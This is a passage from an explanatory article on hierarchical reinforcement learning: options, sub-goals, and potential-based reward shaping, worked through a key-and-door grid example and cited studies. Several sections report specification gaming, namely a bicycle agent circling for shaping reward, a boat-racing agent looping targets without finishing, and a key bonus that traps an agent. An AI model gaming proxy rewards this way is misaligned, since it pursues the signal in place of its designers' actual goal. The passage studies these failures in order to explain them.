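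Bacon and colleagues tested the method in a grid of four rooms connected by doorways, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. After 1,000 episodes they moved the goal. On average over 350 runs, the option-critic agent recovered faster than two agents without options. Its options were also more likely to stop near doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways mattered. This is fairly direct evidence that a fixed reward can lead an agent to divide a task at sensible places, provided its designers have built in separate parts that can represent the divisions.

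Sutton and colleagues take a middle course. Each of their options has a sub-goal, but it also keeps the main reward in its own objective. They call the problem that such an option solves a reward-respecting sub-task. An option that stops after k steps tries to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹[rₖ + z(sₖ)]

where the r terms are the ordinary rewards along the way and z is a stopping value for the state in which the option ends. The stopping value is

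z(s) = V(s) + (w̄ − w)x(s)

Here x(s) is how strongly some feature, such as "at the hallway", is present in state s. The weight w is how much the feature currently adds to the agent's estimate of value, and w̄ is one of the highest values w has taken. The option's objective therefore favors reaching states that have the feature and are valuable in other ways, and it includes any losses on the way there.

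With w̄ set to 1, the option in the two-room world went around the penalty area to the hallway. With w̄ set to 100, it took the shortest path through the penalties, because the bonus for reaching the sub-goal outweighed the reward lost along the way. A sub-goal can therefore fail to serve the task even when the objective includes the main reward, if the bonus is too large relative to that reward.

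Sutton and colleagues then compared four kinds of option in a four-room world where a third of all moves went in an unintended direction. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options, options derived from the layout of the rooms, and finally option-critic's options. A planner with no options was slow at first but eventually reached slightly higher estimates than all the others, though the difference may not be significant. Reward-respecting options therefore sped up planning but did not improve the final policy. The researchers had also picked the hallways as features by hand, which left the agent with less to discover.

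Under their rule for choosing features, a sub-task is worth setting up only if the feature's contribution to value is sometimes high and sometimes low. If the contribution never changed, the agent could learn it once and would have nothing left to plan. Having the key meets this condition in a building where the door is locked on some days and open on others. An agent could keep "fetch the key" as a skill and use it only on days when the door is locked.

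### Sutton's OaK architecture

Sutton has made this idea part of a larger design called OaK (Options and Knowledge). The 2022 paper on reward-respecting sub-tasks had already described OaK as an extension of its work. Sutton presented the design in a talk whose abstract appears in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), and on 13 May 2026 he lectured at MIT on his vision of superintelligence. According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, he considers large-scale pretraining and large language models a "dead end" for achieving superintelligence and favours agents that keep learning from experience after deployment.

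His abstract, published by MIT CSAIL, lists five steps. The agent creates a new feature, sets itself the sub-problem of achieving it, learns to solve the sub-problem, learns a model of what the solution leads to, and plans with that model. For the key, the feature would be "has the key" and the solution would be the option "fetch the key". The model would predict that this option ends at K with no reward, and by planning with the model, the agent would find that fetching the key makes leaving possible.

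The agent repeats these steps continually, so the designers never draw up a list of sub-goals. Sutton and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a feature's usefulness in planning should influence which features the agent forms next. This would add a second link between the choice of sub-goals and the main reward, which is already a term in each option's objective. Sutton offers OaK as an outline that draws on many existing pieces of work, so for now the evidence for it concerns those pieces. In the 2022 experiments, the steps ran one after another in small grids, with features the researchers supplied.

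### Options that shrink or take over

The main reward gives an agent little reason to keep its options. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) notes that options trained to maximise return tend to disappear in the long run, because an agent can solve any Markov decision process with single actions alone.

Option-critic's stopping rule shows how this happens. If the agent always picks the best option available, V(s) equals the highest of the Q values, so A(s, o) is never positive. Each update can then make an option more likely to stop, but never less likely. Eventually the options may last only one step, so the agent is back to choosing single actions.

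Jean Harb and colleagues introduced a remedy called a deliberation cost, η (eta), which replaces A with A + η in the update. An option then becomes more likely to stop only if it is worse than the alternative by more than η. With η at 0.05, an option worth 0.03 less than the best one would keep running. This term makes options last longer, but the designers add it to the objective, so the length of the options no longer follows from the task's reward alone.

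The opposite failure is for one option to take over the whole task. In the key-and-door world, an option that goes left without the key, right with it, and stops only at E has a return of 0.729, the same as the two options in the table above or four single moves. The main reward therefore doesn't favor any of these ways of dividing the task. Sutton and colleagues guard against this failure by requiring each option's stopping value to differ from the agent's ordinary estimate of value. They explain that if the two were equal, the sub-task would approximate the main task, and solving it would probably add nothing new.

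They saw a related problem when they examined option-critic's options in the four-room world. The agent reached the goal by near-optimal routes, but it rarely learned four distinct, useful options, and some options resembled random policies in much of the grid. This was partly because the agent learned only about states its options were likely to visit, while the planner needed good estimates everywhere. A different planner might therefore have made better use of the same options.

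Even without these failures, there may be no ideal length for an option, because long options are efficient but short ones are flexible. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes work on this trade-off by Harutyunyan and colleagues, who proposed learning short options from the experience of longer ones.

### Managers whose workers keep changing

Two-level agents have a different difficulty because the manager and the worker learn at the same time. If the manager chooses K early in training and the worker wanders into a wall, the manager learns that K is a poor sub-goal, even though the same choice would succeed a thousand episodes later. The worker has to learn to reach sub-goals that keep changing.

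Two earlier methods reduce the problem. HIRO relabels old attempts with sub-goals that fit what the worker did, so the worker seems more consistent than it was. HRAC restricts the manager to sub-goals the worker can reach within a set number of steps. Srivastava and Jerath (2026) argue in *S3* (Stable Subgoal Selection) that a sub-goal should be predictable as well as reachable. If a worker sometimes gets through a narrow doorway but nearly always reaches a nearby junction, the manager should prefer the junction.

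To measure predictability, they train a separate network on records of where the worker started, which sub-goal it received and where it ended up several steps later. The network predicts a spread of possible end points for each sub-goal. The manager then receives an extra reward based on the variance of that spread, in the form

extra reward = γΦ(next) − Φ(present), with Φ = −β × variance

where β sets the strength of the effect. This is potential-based shaping, which the next section explains, and Srivastava and Jerath chose it because it is meant to leave the best policy unchanged. Their printed algorithm omits the factor γ, so that guarantee may not apply exactly to the version they ran.

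The three tests of S3 used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. In Ant Maze it walks around a corridor, in Ant Push it has to move a block out of the way, and in Ant Fall it has to push a block into a gap and then cross the gap. Each method had five million training steps and five runs. The table gives the average share of episodes that reached the final goal, with standard errors.

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
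|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4% ± 5.4 | 5.9% ± 5.9 | 0% ± 0 |
| Ant Push | 18.6% ± 10.7 | 13.4% ± 10.1 | 18.0% ± 18.0 |
| Ant Maze | 82.7% ± 2.4 | 79.0% ± 6.7 | 83.2% ± 3.9 |

Only Ant Fall shows a clear gain, and it is also the task where one would most expect a gain, since a small error in placing the block can't be undone. On Ant Push, the differences are much smaller than the margins of error, and on Ant Maze, S3 and HRAC are practically equal.

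A manager that prefers predictable outcomes might choose sub-goals that require almost no movement. Srivastava and Jerath checked for this in Ant Push by plotting where the worker would end up at different points in training. Early on, many end points fell in an area from which the robot could push the block so that it closed off the goal. Later they clustered near the sub-goal and away from that area, so the worker was still making progress. S3 stabilises the choice of sub-goals while the worker is learning, which is separate from whether a sub-goal lasts once the rewards or the building change.

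### How much the hierarchy contributes

Srivastava and Jerath compared S3 only with other hierarchical methods, so their results can't show whether a manager and a worker were needed. Nachum and colleagues had investigated this in 2019 on four tasks with the same kind of robot, where hierarchical agents did well and ordinary agents made almost no progress. The researchers wanted to know whether the hierarchy made good behaviour easier to learn or only easier to find.

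In the first experiment, an ordinary "shadow" agent with no manager trained alongside a hierarchical one. The shadow agent took 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience and the rest from its own. If sub-goals made learning easier, it should have fallen behind even with this help. When each update used the rewards from several steps instead of one, it performed about as well as the hierarchical agent on three of the tasks and slightly worse on the maze. Multi-step updates were not enough without the hierarchical agent's experience.

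Nachum and colleagues then tested two simpler ways to explore without a hierarchy. In one, an agent that pursued the task reward shared control with an agent that practised reaching random positions. In the other, five agents that all pursued the task reward took turns at random, each keeping control for several steps. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the hierarchy's benefit came from better exploration.

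This makes sense in the key-and-door world, because a manager that keeps sending the worker to distant places makes an early success more likely. Once the agent has found the exit, however, an ordinary policy can learn the same route, and the sub-goals are no longer needed. Nachum and colleagues limit their conclusion to the designs and tasks they tried, and they didn't test whether sub-goals help an agent transfer what it has learned to a new task. Their agents also didn't plan with a model, and Sutton and colleagues later found that options help with that kind of planning.

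*A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) suggests that even exploration may not require explicit sub-goals. The paper's agent had no manager and explored better than several agents that received sub-goals or generated their own.

### Plans inside an agent without sub-goal parts

Training might produce something in an ordinary neural network that plays the role of an option or sub-goal, even though no component is labelled as one. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for this using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. Planning ahead helps because a bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

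The agent was a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network with a memory laid out in squares like the board. It ran three rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues trained it for 250 million steps without giving it a model of the game or a planning procedure. Earlier researchers found that agents of this type solve more puzzles if they have extra time before the first move. That resembles planning, but complicated learned habits might produce the same effect.

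Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would represent, for every square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible value for each. They trained probes to predict both from the part of the agent's memory that corresponds to the square. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so most of the information must have come from the agent's own processing.

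Together, the answers for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some puzzles the agent first formed a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate with each round of computation.

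To test whether the agent used the information the probes could decode, Bush and colleagues tried changing its plan. They built puzzles with a short and a long route to the same result. In the agent's memory, they added the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. They used 200 puzzles of each type and, for comparison, repeated the trials with patterns from random probes.

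| Layer of the network | Agent's route, real patterns | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route, real patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random patterns varied widely between probes, but the real patterns did better in every layer. This is good evidence that the agent acts on the plans the probes detect. The plans also appeared at about the same point in training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra thinking time.

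The Sokoban agent represents particular pushes and acts on them, which the strict standard for a sub-goal requires. It also responds to new information to some extent, since it changed its plans when walls appeared or disappeared. But a new wall only changes how to deliver a box, and delivering it is still worthwhile. A closer equivalent to removing the door would be to make one of the boxes irrelevant and check whether the agent still planned a route for it.

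These sub-goals are also temporary, because the agent makes a new plan for each puzzle. Its ability to plan lasts from one puzzle to the next. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, which may make these plans unusually easy to learn and to read. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from another type of network and from a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

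### Skills learned from one goal state

Liu and colleagues also used an agent without built-in sub-goals, but they gave it a goal instead of a designed reward. The agent saw a single example of the state it should reach, such as a block in the left-hand bin, and received no demonstrations or measure of distance to the goal. In a world with separate states, this objective is equivalent to a reward of 1 at the goal state and 0 elsewhere, so naming E as the goal of the key-and-door world would set essentially the same task as before. A robot arm's positions are continuous, so the agent would never match the example exactly and would never receive such a reward.

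The agent learns from failed attempts by predicting where its actions lead. One network turns the current state and action into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a possible future state. Training increases the product of the two lists when the future state did follow and reduces it for states picked from elsewhere. The policy then learns to choose actions that make this product high for a given goal. It trains with many past states as goals, but the agent aims only for the one difficult goal when it collects new experience.

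Three of the tasks involved a robot arm and the fourth was a spiral maze. A policy of random actions never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each arm task or 400,000 at the maze. The agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts at putting a lid on a box, 9,329 at moving a block between bins, 15,895 at inserting a peg, and 11,724 in the maze. It did better than a version that practised on goals people had chosen, ranging from easy to hard, and better than a standard algorithm with detailed rewards for progress.

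Before its first success, the agent learned to move the arm, then to push the block, and then to pick it up. These stages look like sub-goals, but their order may simply reflect the physics of the task, since an arm can't push a block before it can reach it. Some early behaviour, such as knocking the lid over or pushing the block far away, had no clear connection to the goal. Separate training runs also ended with different methods. One agent pushed the block against the wall and flicked it into the other bin, while another picked it up and dropped it in. Only one of these solutions included lifting the block, although both agents had the same goal.

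Liu and colleagues say they don't understand why the method works so well. When they replaced the two networks with a single one, exploration from a single goal was no longer effective, so the learned representations seem to matter. They didn't test, as Bush and colleagues did for Sokoban, whether those representations contain intermediate goals that guide the agent's actions. Because the policy accepts any state as a goal, someone could give it the state in which the gripper holds the block. During the task, though, it receives only the final goal, and the experiments don't show whether it represents holding the block as an intermediate goal.

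## Reward shaping and its link to learned values

Liu and colleagues gave their agent a goal but no reward for progress. Designers often do the opposite and add rewards to the original ones to guide or speed up learning, which is called reward shaping. "Shaping" comes from animal training, in which a trainer first rewards rough approximations to a behaviour and then only closer ones. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) list early uses in robotics. Gullapalli and Barto trained a robot to press keys on a keyboard in 1992, and in 1994 Mataric gave a group of mobile robots intermediate rewards while they learned to forage.

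Reward shaping adds a reward F to the original reward R at each step, so the agent trains on R + F. The designers still want a policy that does well on R alone. Shaping is therefore safe only if the best policy for R + F is also a best policy for R.

### The bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe a well-known failure. They trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in his lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned rewards on the part of each circle where it headed towards the goal and was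 not punished on the rest.

Klassen gives a simpler version with numbers. Each move gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal. A forward move therefore gives 2 and a backward move gives -1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. If it doesn't discount later rewards, it can collect more than 100 by repeating this indefinitely instead of reaching the goal.

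### A bonus for the key

The same thing can happen in the key-and-door world. Suppose the designers give the agent a bonus b each time it picks up the key, and the agent can now drop the key at K and pick it up again, taking one step each.

An agent that is holding the key at K can leave, which is worth 0.81. It can also drop the key and pick it up for ever, earning b on the second step, the fourth, the sixth and so on. That is worth

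0.9b + 0.9³b + 0.9⁵b + … = 0.9b / (1 − 0.81) = 0.9b / 0.19

Staying is better than leaving if 0.9b / 0.19 is more than 0.81, which is true when the bonus b is above about 0.171. With a bonus of 0.2, staying is worth about 0.947, so the agent never leaves, even though the reward at the exit is five times the bonus.

The threshold is the value lost to a two-move delay. If the agent leaves, it reaches S one step later, where the value is 0.9. If it drops the key instead, it can collect b one step later, but the value of 0.81 at K is then another step away and is discounted to 0.729. The bonus has to make up the difference, 0.9 − 0.729, which is also the value that holding the key added at S.

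The designers can prevent this by taking something back when the agent drops the key. They choose a function Φ (phi), called a potential, that is 0.2 in every state where the agent has the key and 0 everywhere else, including at E. For a step from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

| Step | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.18 |
| Drop the key | 0.9 × 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |
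| Move with the key, without leaving | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.02 |
| Enter E | 0.9 × 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |

For an agent holding the key at K, one round of dropping it and picking it up is now worth −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.18 = −0.038. Each further round counts for 0.81 as much as the one before, so endless repetition is worth −0.038 / 0.19 = −0.2. The shaping rewards for leaving are −0.02 − 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.81 × 0.2, which is also −0.2. Shaping adds the same −0.2 to every other course of action from that state. Leaving is therefore worth 0.61, which is still 0.81 more than endless repetition.

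The penalty for entering E cancels what the agent gained by picking up the key. Over a whole episode from the start, where the potential is 0, the shaping rewards add up to 0, so the shortest route still has a return of 0.729.

### Why the potential works

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding a shaping reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) does not change which policies are optimal. This holds for any potential function Φ in any Markov decision process.

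One way to prove this is to add up the shaping rewards. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. Everything between the two ends cancels in this way, which mathematicians call a telescoping sum, and what remains is

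γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends, the first term shrinks to 0 as N grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the episode ends in a state with potential 0, the first term is 0. In both cases, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀). The agent is already in s₀, so its choices can't affect this amount and their ranking stays the same.

The argument applies to any policy, including poor ones. Klassen points out that potential-based shaping therefore also preserves near-optimal policies, so an agent that falls slightly short of the best return with shaping falls short by the same amount without it.

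Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary in a limited sense. Any other added reward changes the best policy in some possible world, though not necessarily in every world where a designer might use it. Such a reward may therefore lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer makes further assumptions about the world.

No potential can produce a plain bonus of 0.1 for picking up the key. Staying at K with the key earns no bonus, so the potential there would have to be 0. Dropping the key earns nothing either, so the potential without the key would also have to be 0, and then picking it up could not earn 0.1. The bonus is still harmless here, because picking up and dropping the key forever is worth only 0.474, while leaving is worth 0.81. If the designers halve the reward at the exit to 0.5, leaving is worth only 0.405, so the agent stays to collect the bonus.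 Without the bonus, the same change would not alter the agent's best behaviour. Designers who know the building and its rewards can check whether a bonus is small enough, but otherwise they can rely only on the potential-based form.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that every non-trivial environment has safe shaping rewards that are not based on a potential. A safe shaping reward keeps every optimal action optimal and every suboptimal action suboptimal. Potential-based shaping does this by giving all actions the same total adjustment, but the adjustments can differ between actions as long as they never change which actions are best.

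### The end of an episode

If the final state keeps a potential, the sum still contains the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where and when the agent finishes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. An agent that starts from a state with a potential of 0 receives 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second. If γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent prefers the state with no reward.

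The remedy is to set the potential to 0 in the state where an episode ends. This includes episodes cut off by a time limit, which can end in any state. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward for the last step to 0 instead, and he explains why that doesn't work. In the key-and-door world, this change would remove the 0.2 penalty for entering E. The shaping rewards on the shortest route would then add up to about 0.146 instead of 0, so the agent would keep part of what it had gained from picking up the key. With two exits, such differences could make the agent choose the wrong one.

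### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to improve a potential as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that they can do so without changing the best policy if each shaping reward uses the potentials that applied when the agent arrived in the two states:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the arrival times. The sum still telescopes, because the potential the agent gains on entering a state is the one it loses on leaving. The potential doesn't have to converge. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated their result with potentials that kept taking random values throughout training.

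Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed learning a potential that depends on both the state and the agent's action from arbitrary advice, such as "go right or down" in a grid. They claimed that the best policy would be unaffected if all the potentials started at 0. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that this claim was wrong. The term left over when the shaping rewards are summed is the current potential of the state and action, not the initial one. Since the current potential can differ between actions, the agent may settle on a worse policy.

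The original experiments did not reveal the problem because they used good advice. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction, but with it, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their own method pushes the agent's choices towards the advice at the start of training, then gradually reduces this influence to zero, so the agent ends up following the original reward alone.

### Potentials built from sub-goals

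A potential can also tell an agent which intermediate steps the designers think are useful. Ng and colleagues tried this in a grid where the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. As Klassen presents it, one of their potentials was

Φ(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t

where n is the number of flags the agent has picked up and t is an estimate of the number of moves needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 20, the potential rises from −18 with no flags to −2 with all four, and each flag adds 4. The agent therefore gains something at each stage, but the gains cancel by the end of the task if the designers apply Grześ's condition.

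Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, asked ten participants with no special knowledge of the subject to list sub-goals, in order, for two navigation tasks and a task in which a robot picks up an object. The potential was a constant multiplied by the number of sub-goals the agent had reached so far.

Agents with this shaping learned faster than agents with no shaping, with randomly chosen sub-goals, or with a simpler potential that was high only in the sub-goal states. The key-and-door world illustrates the weakness of the simpler potential. If only the square K had a potential of 0.2, the agent would gain 0.18 on arriving and lose 0.2 on the next step, just as it began to use the key. When the potential depends on having the key, the agent loses only 0.02 on that step.

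Okudo and Yamada prove that their method preserves the optimal policy, using a telescoping sum over an infinite sequence of states. Their printed algorithm does not set the potential to 0 at the end of an episode, so the proof may not cover it.

### Learned values have the same form

Temporal-difference learning produces a very similar signal without anyone designing it. On a step with no reward, the temporal-difference error is

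γV(s′) − V(s)

which is a potential-based shaping reward with Φ = V. For the step into K in the fourth episode of the earlier example, a designer who had used the agent's current estimates as potentials would have given it a shaping reward of 0.729, exactly the size of its error.

Wiewiora (2003) proved a closer connection in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. He considered agents that store a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the return from taking that action. One learner receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s) in every state s. The two learners then go through the same sequence of experiences.

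Suppose holding the key has a potential of 0.2 and the first learner's Q-values all start at 0. When this learner first picks up the key, it gets a shaping reward of 0.18, so its error is 0 + 0.18 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.18. The second learner gets no shaping reward, but it already values the next state at 0.2, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 − 0, which is also 0.18.

The general proof is by induction. If the two learners have changed their Q-values by the same amounts so far, their next errors are also equal, because γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) enters the first learner's error as a reward and the second learner's error through its initial values. The two learners' Q-values therefore always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect any rule that selects actions based only on the gaps between their Q-values. Nearly all the usual rules do this, including always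 taking the action with the highest Q-value and the common ways of adding random exploration.

A potential-based bonus for the key is therefore equivalent to an initial guess that having the key is worth 0.2. The agent then corrects this guess as it would any other estimate. Wiewiora concludes that, when the states are separate and the agent can store a value for each, designers might as well set the initial values instead of adding shaping rewards. The equivalence requires a fixed potential, as Devlin and Kudenko proved that no initial values can reproduce the effect of a potential that changes later.

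### The best possible potential

If a potential acts as an initial guess about value, the ideal potential should be V*, the value of each state under the best policy. The values from the key-and-door world confirm this.

| Step | Original reward | Shaping reward with Φ = V* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start to K | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0 | 0 |
| From the start, push at the shut door | 0 | 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.729 = −0.073 | −0.073 |
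| From K with the key to S | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0 |
| From S with the key back to K | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 | −0.171 |
| From S with the key to D | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| From D back to S | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |
| From D to E | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

Every correct move totals 0 and every mistake brings an immediate penalty, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would find the best route, including its first step, which leads away from the exit. Klassen notes that the best return is then 0 from every state, which makes learning easy.

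Anyone who knew V* would already have solved the task, so designers have to approximate it. In a grid without flags, Ng and colleagues used the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8 because about a fifth of attempted moves went in a random direction. Okudo and Yamada present their sub-goals as another approximation, for designers who don't have the learned values in advance.

### Are learned values a kind of shaping?

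Learned values are clearly a form of reward shaping in one respect, because they turn a distant reward into a signal at every step. That signal has the form that a careful designer would choose.

But the agent uses the error only to correct its estimates of the return, so the values don't become part of the objective. Once the estimates are right, the error is 0 at every step of the best route in this world. By contrast, a designer's shaping reward of 0.18 for the key would continue throughout training.

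Even if the agent did add up its errors as though they were rewards, its ranking of policies wouldn't change. By the same telescoping argument, the discounted errors in an episode add up to the return minus the initial estimate for the first state. In the fourth episode of the example, the only error was 0.729 at the first step, which equals the return of 0.729 minus the initial estimate of 0. Adding up the errors is harmless because V(s) is subtracted at each step. An agent that counted a state's value as a reward each time it arrived there would be getting something more like the unrestricted key bonus, a mistake that the next section examines.

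Learned values also come from the reward itself, while a designer's potential comes from the designer's beliefs about the task. If someone props the door open, an agent that keeps learning can learn that the key is worth nothing at S, but the designer's potential would stay at 0.2 until the designer changed it. The best policy would still be to leave directly, which is worth 0.9 from the start, compared with 0.729 for fetching the key first, with or without shaping. But the agent would still receive 0.18 for each detour to the key and would have to learn that it loses this amount again by the time it leaves.

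A trained agent in the altered building is much like one whose designers gave it poor initial values. Grześ notes that Q-learning, a standard method for learning Q-values, reaches the optimal values from any starting point if the learning rate decreases in a suitable way. The agent must also keep trying the alternatives. An outdated value for the key can therefore delay the new policy, but the agent can still learn it unless it stops exploring or its designers stop training it.

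### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers which policy is best but not how quickly an agent finds it. Suppose the designers of the key-and-door world forget about the door and set each square's potential to −0.1 times its number of moves from E. The potential is then −0.3 at K, −0.2 at S, −0.1 at D and 0 at E. At the start, pushing at the shut door earns 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.2 = 0.02, while fetching the key earns 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.2 = −0.07.

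Fetching the key is still the best policy. With shaping, the shortest route is worth 0.929 and pushing at the door forever is worth 0.2, so the gap is 0.729, the same as before. But a new agent hasn't learned this, and its first rewards encourage it to stay at the door. It may take longer to find the exit than it would without shaping, and if the designers stop training too soon, the agent will still be pushing at the locked door.

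Wiewiora describes a more general version of this problem. If an agent's initial values are too low, the time it needs to find a goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the world has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent tries something else whenever an action turns out worse than it estimated. A potential has the same effect as initial values, so a badly chosen one can make exploration much slower.

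This qualifies a claim in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026). The method gives a small vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text, a short description of the goal and pairs of images from the task. The model judges which image in each pair is closer to the goal. A second network learns from many of these judgements to score each state, and this score is used as the potential. The potential is always below 0.9 and drops to 0 when an episode ends. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, so the total reward for that final step is still positive.

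An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, used such scores directly as the reward, so errors in the judgements could lead the agent to pursue the wrong thing. Müller and Kudenko argue that when the scores are used as a potential instead, errors only reduce how much shaping speeds up learning. They report faster learning on simulated robot tasks from two collections, Meta-World and Franka Kitchen, even though the small models' judgements were less accurate than those of larger ones. This is good evidence that imperfect potentials can help. But systematically wrong judgements, like the distance potential at the locked door, could make learning slower than it would be without shaping.

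In some tasks the agent needs the extra rewards to learn anything. Forbes and colleagues studied Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very sparse rewards. Researchers often train agents on it with random network distillation, which adds a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The added reward helps the agent explore, but it can also change what the agent pursues. For example, some agents seek out danger, a known behavior that researchers call "dancing with skulls".

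Several earlier methods convert exploration rewards into a form that preserves the best policy. One of them subtracts the agent's total exploration reward at the last step of each episode. Forbes and colleagues found that none of these methods did better in the game than the unconverted reward, which is not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Their own method compares the agent's estimates of future game rewards and future exploration rewards, and changes the exploration reward only when it would make the wrong action look better. This method did better than the unconverted reward, but its guarantee covers only a version that uses correct values, and the agent in the game used estimates.

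Neural networks add a further complication because correcting the value of one state usually changes the network's estimates for similar states, which doesn't happen when an agent stores values in a table. Many agents that use neural networks also reuse old experience stored in a replay buffer. If the potential has changed since the agent stored a step, the shaping rewards in the buffer may no longer cancel. Müller and Kudenko deal with this by recalculating the stored rewards whenever they update the potential. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods in which the guidance changes during training, and concludes that it is still unclear how quickly the guidance can change before learning becomes unstable.

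The practical benefit of potential-based shaping may also be robustness rather than speed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that potential-based shaping made learning only marginally faster but was much less sensitive to the size of the added rewards. This fits the theorem, because a potential ten times as large still cancels by the end of an episode. In the key-and-door world, a plain key bonus of 0.02 is harmless, but a bonus of 0.2 would keep the agent at K for ever.

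## What happens when the means are rewarded

A potential adds reward when the agent reaches a sub-goal and later subtracts it. A plain bonus is easier to write, and designers often use one because it speeds up learning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advised against such bonuses in their 1998 textbook on reinforcement learning. They argued that designers should not use the reward to teach an agent how to reach its goal, because an agent rewarded for sub-goals might achieve them without achieving the goal itself. For example, a chess program rewarded for every captured piece might learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game.

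*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) quotes this advice and recounts a well-known failure that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described in 2016. The designers of a boat-racing agent wanted it to finish laps as quickly as possible, but they rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. Like the bicycle that circled its starting point, the boat learned to collect reward by driving in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the lap.

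### A little value in the reward

Marklund and colleagues constructed a tiny world in which rewarding an agent for useful steps leads to the worst possible result. They published the final version of their paper at the AAAI conference in March 2026.

In their world, the designers want the highest average reward per step over an endless run, with no discounting. The value V* of a state is how much more reward the best policy collects by starting there than its long-run average would give. The agent trains on a proxy reward, r̂, instead of the true reward, r. The proxy conflates reward and value if

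c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

where c is a positive number and k is any constant. These two only rescale and shift the proxy, which doesn't change how it ranks policies. The important number is β, the degree of conflation, which is above 0 and at most 1. It gives the share of value in the mixture.

The world has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay".

| State | True reward | Move | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
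| Common state | 0 | reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise remains | remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | reaches the terminal goal | remains |
| Terminal goal | M | returns to the common state | returns to the common state |

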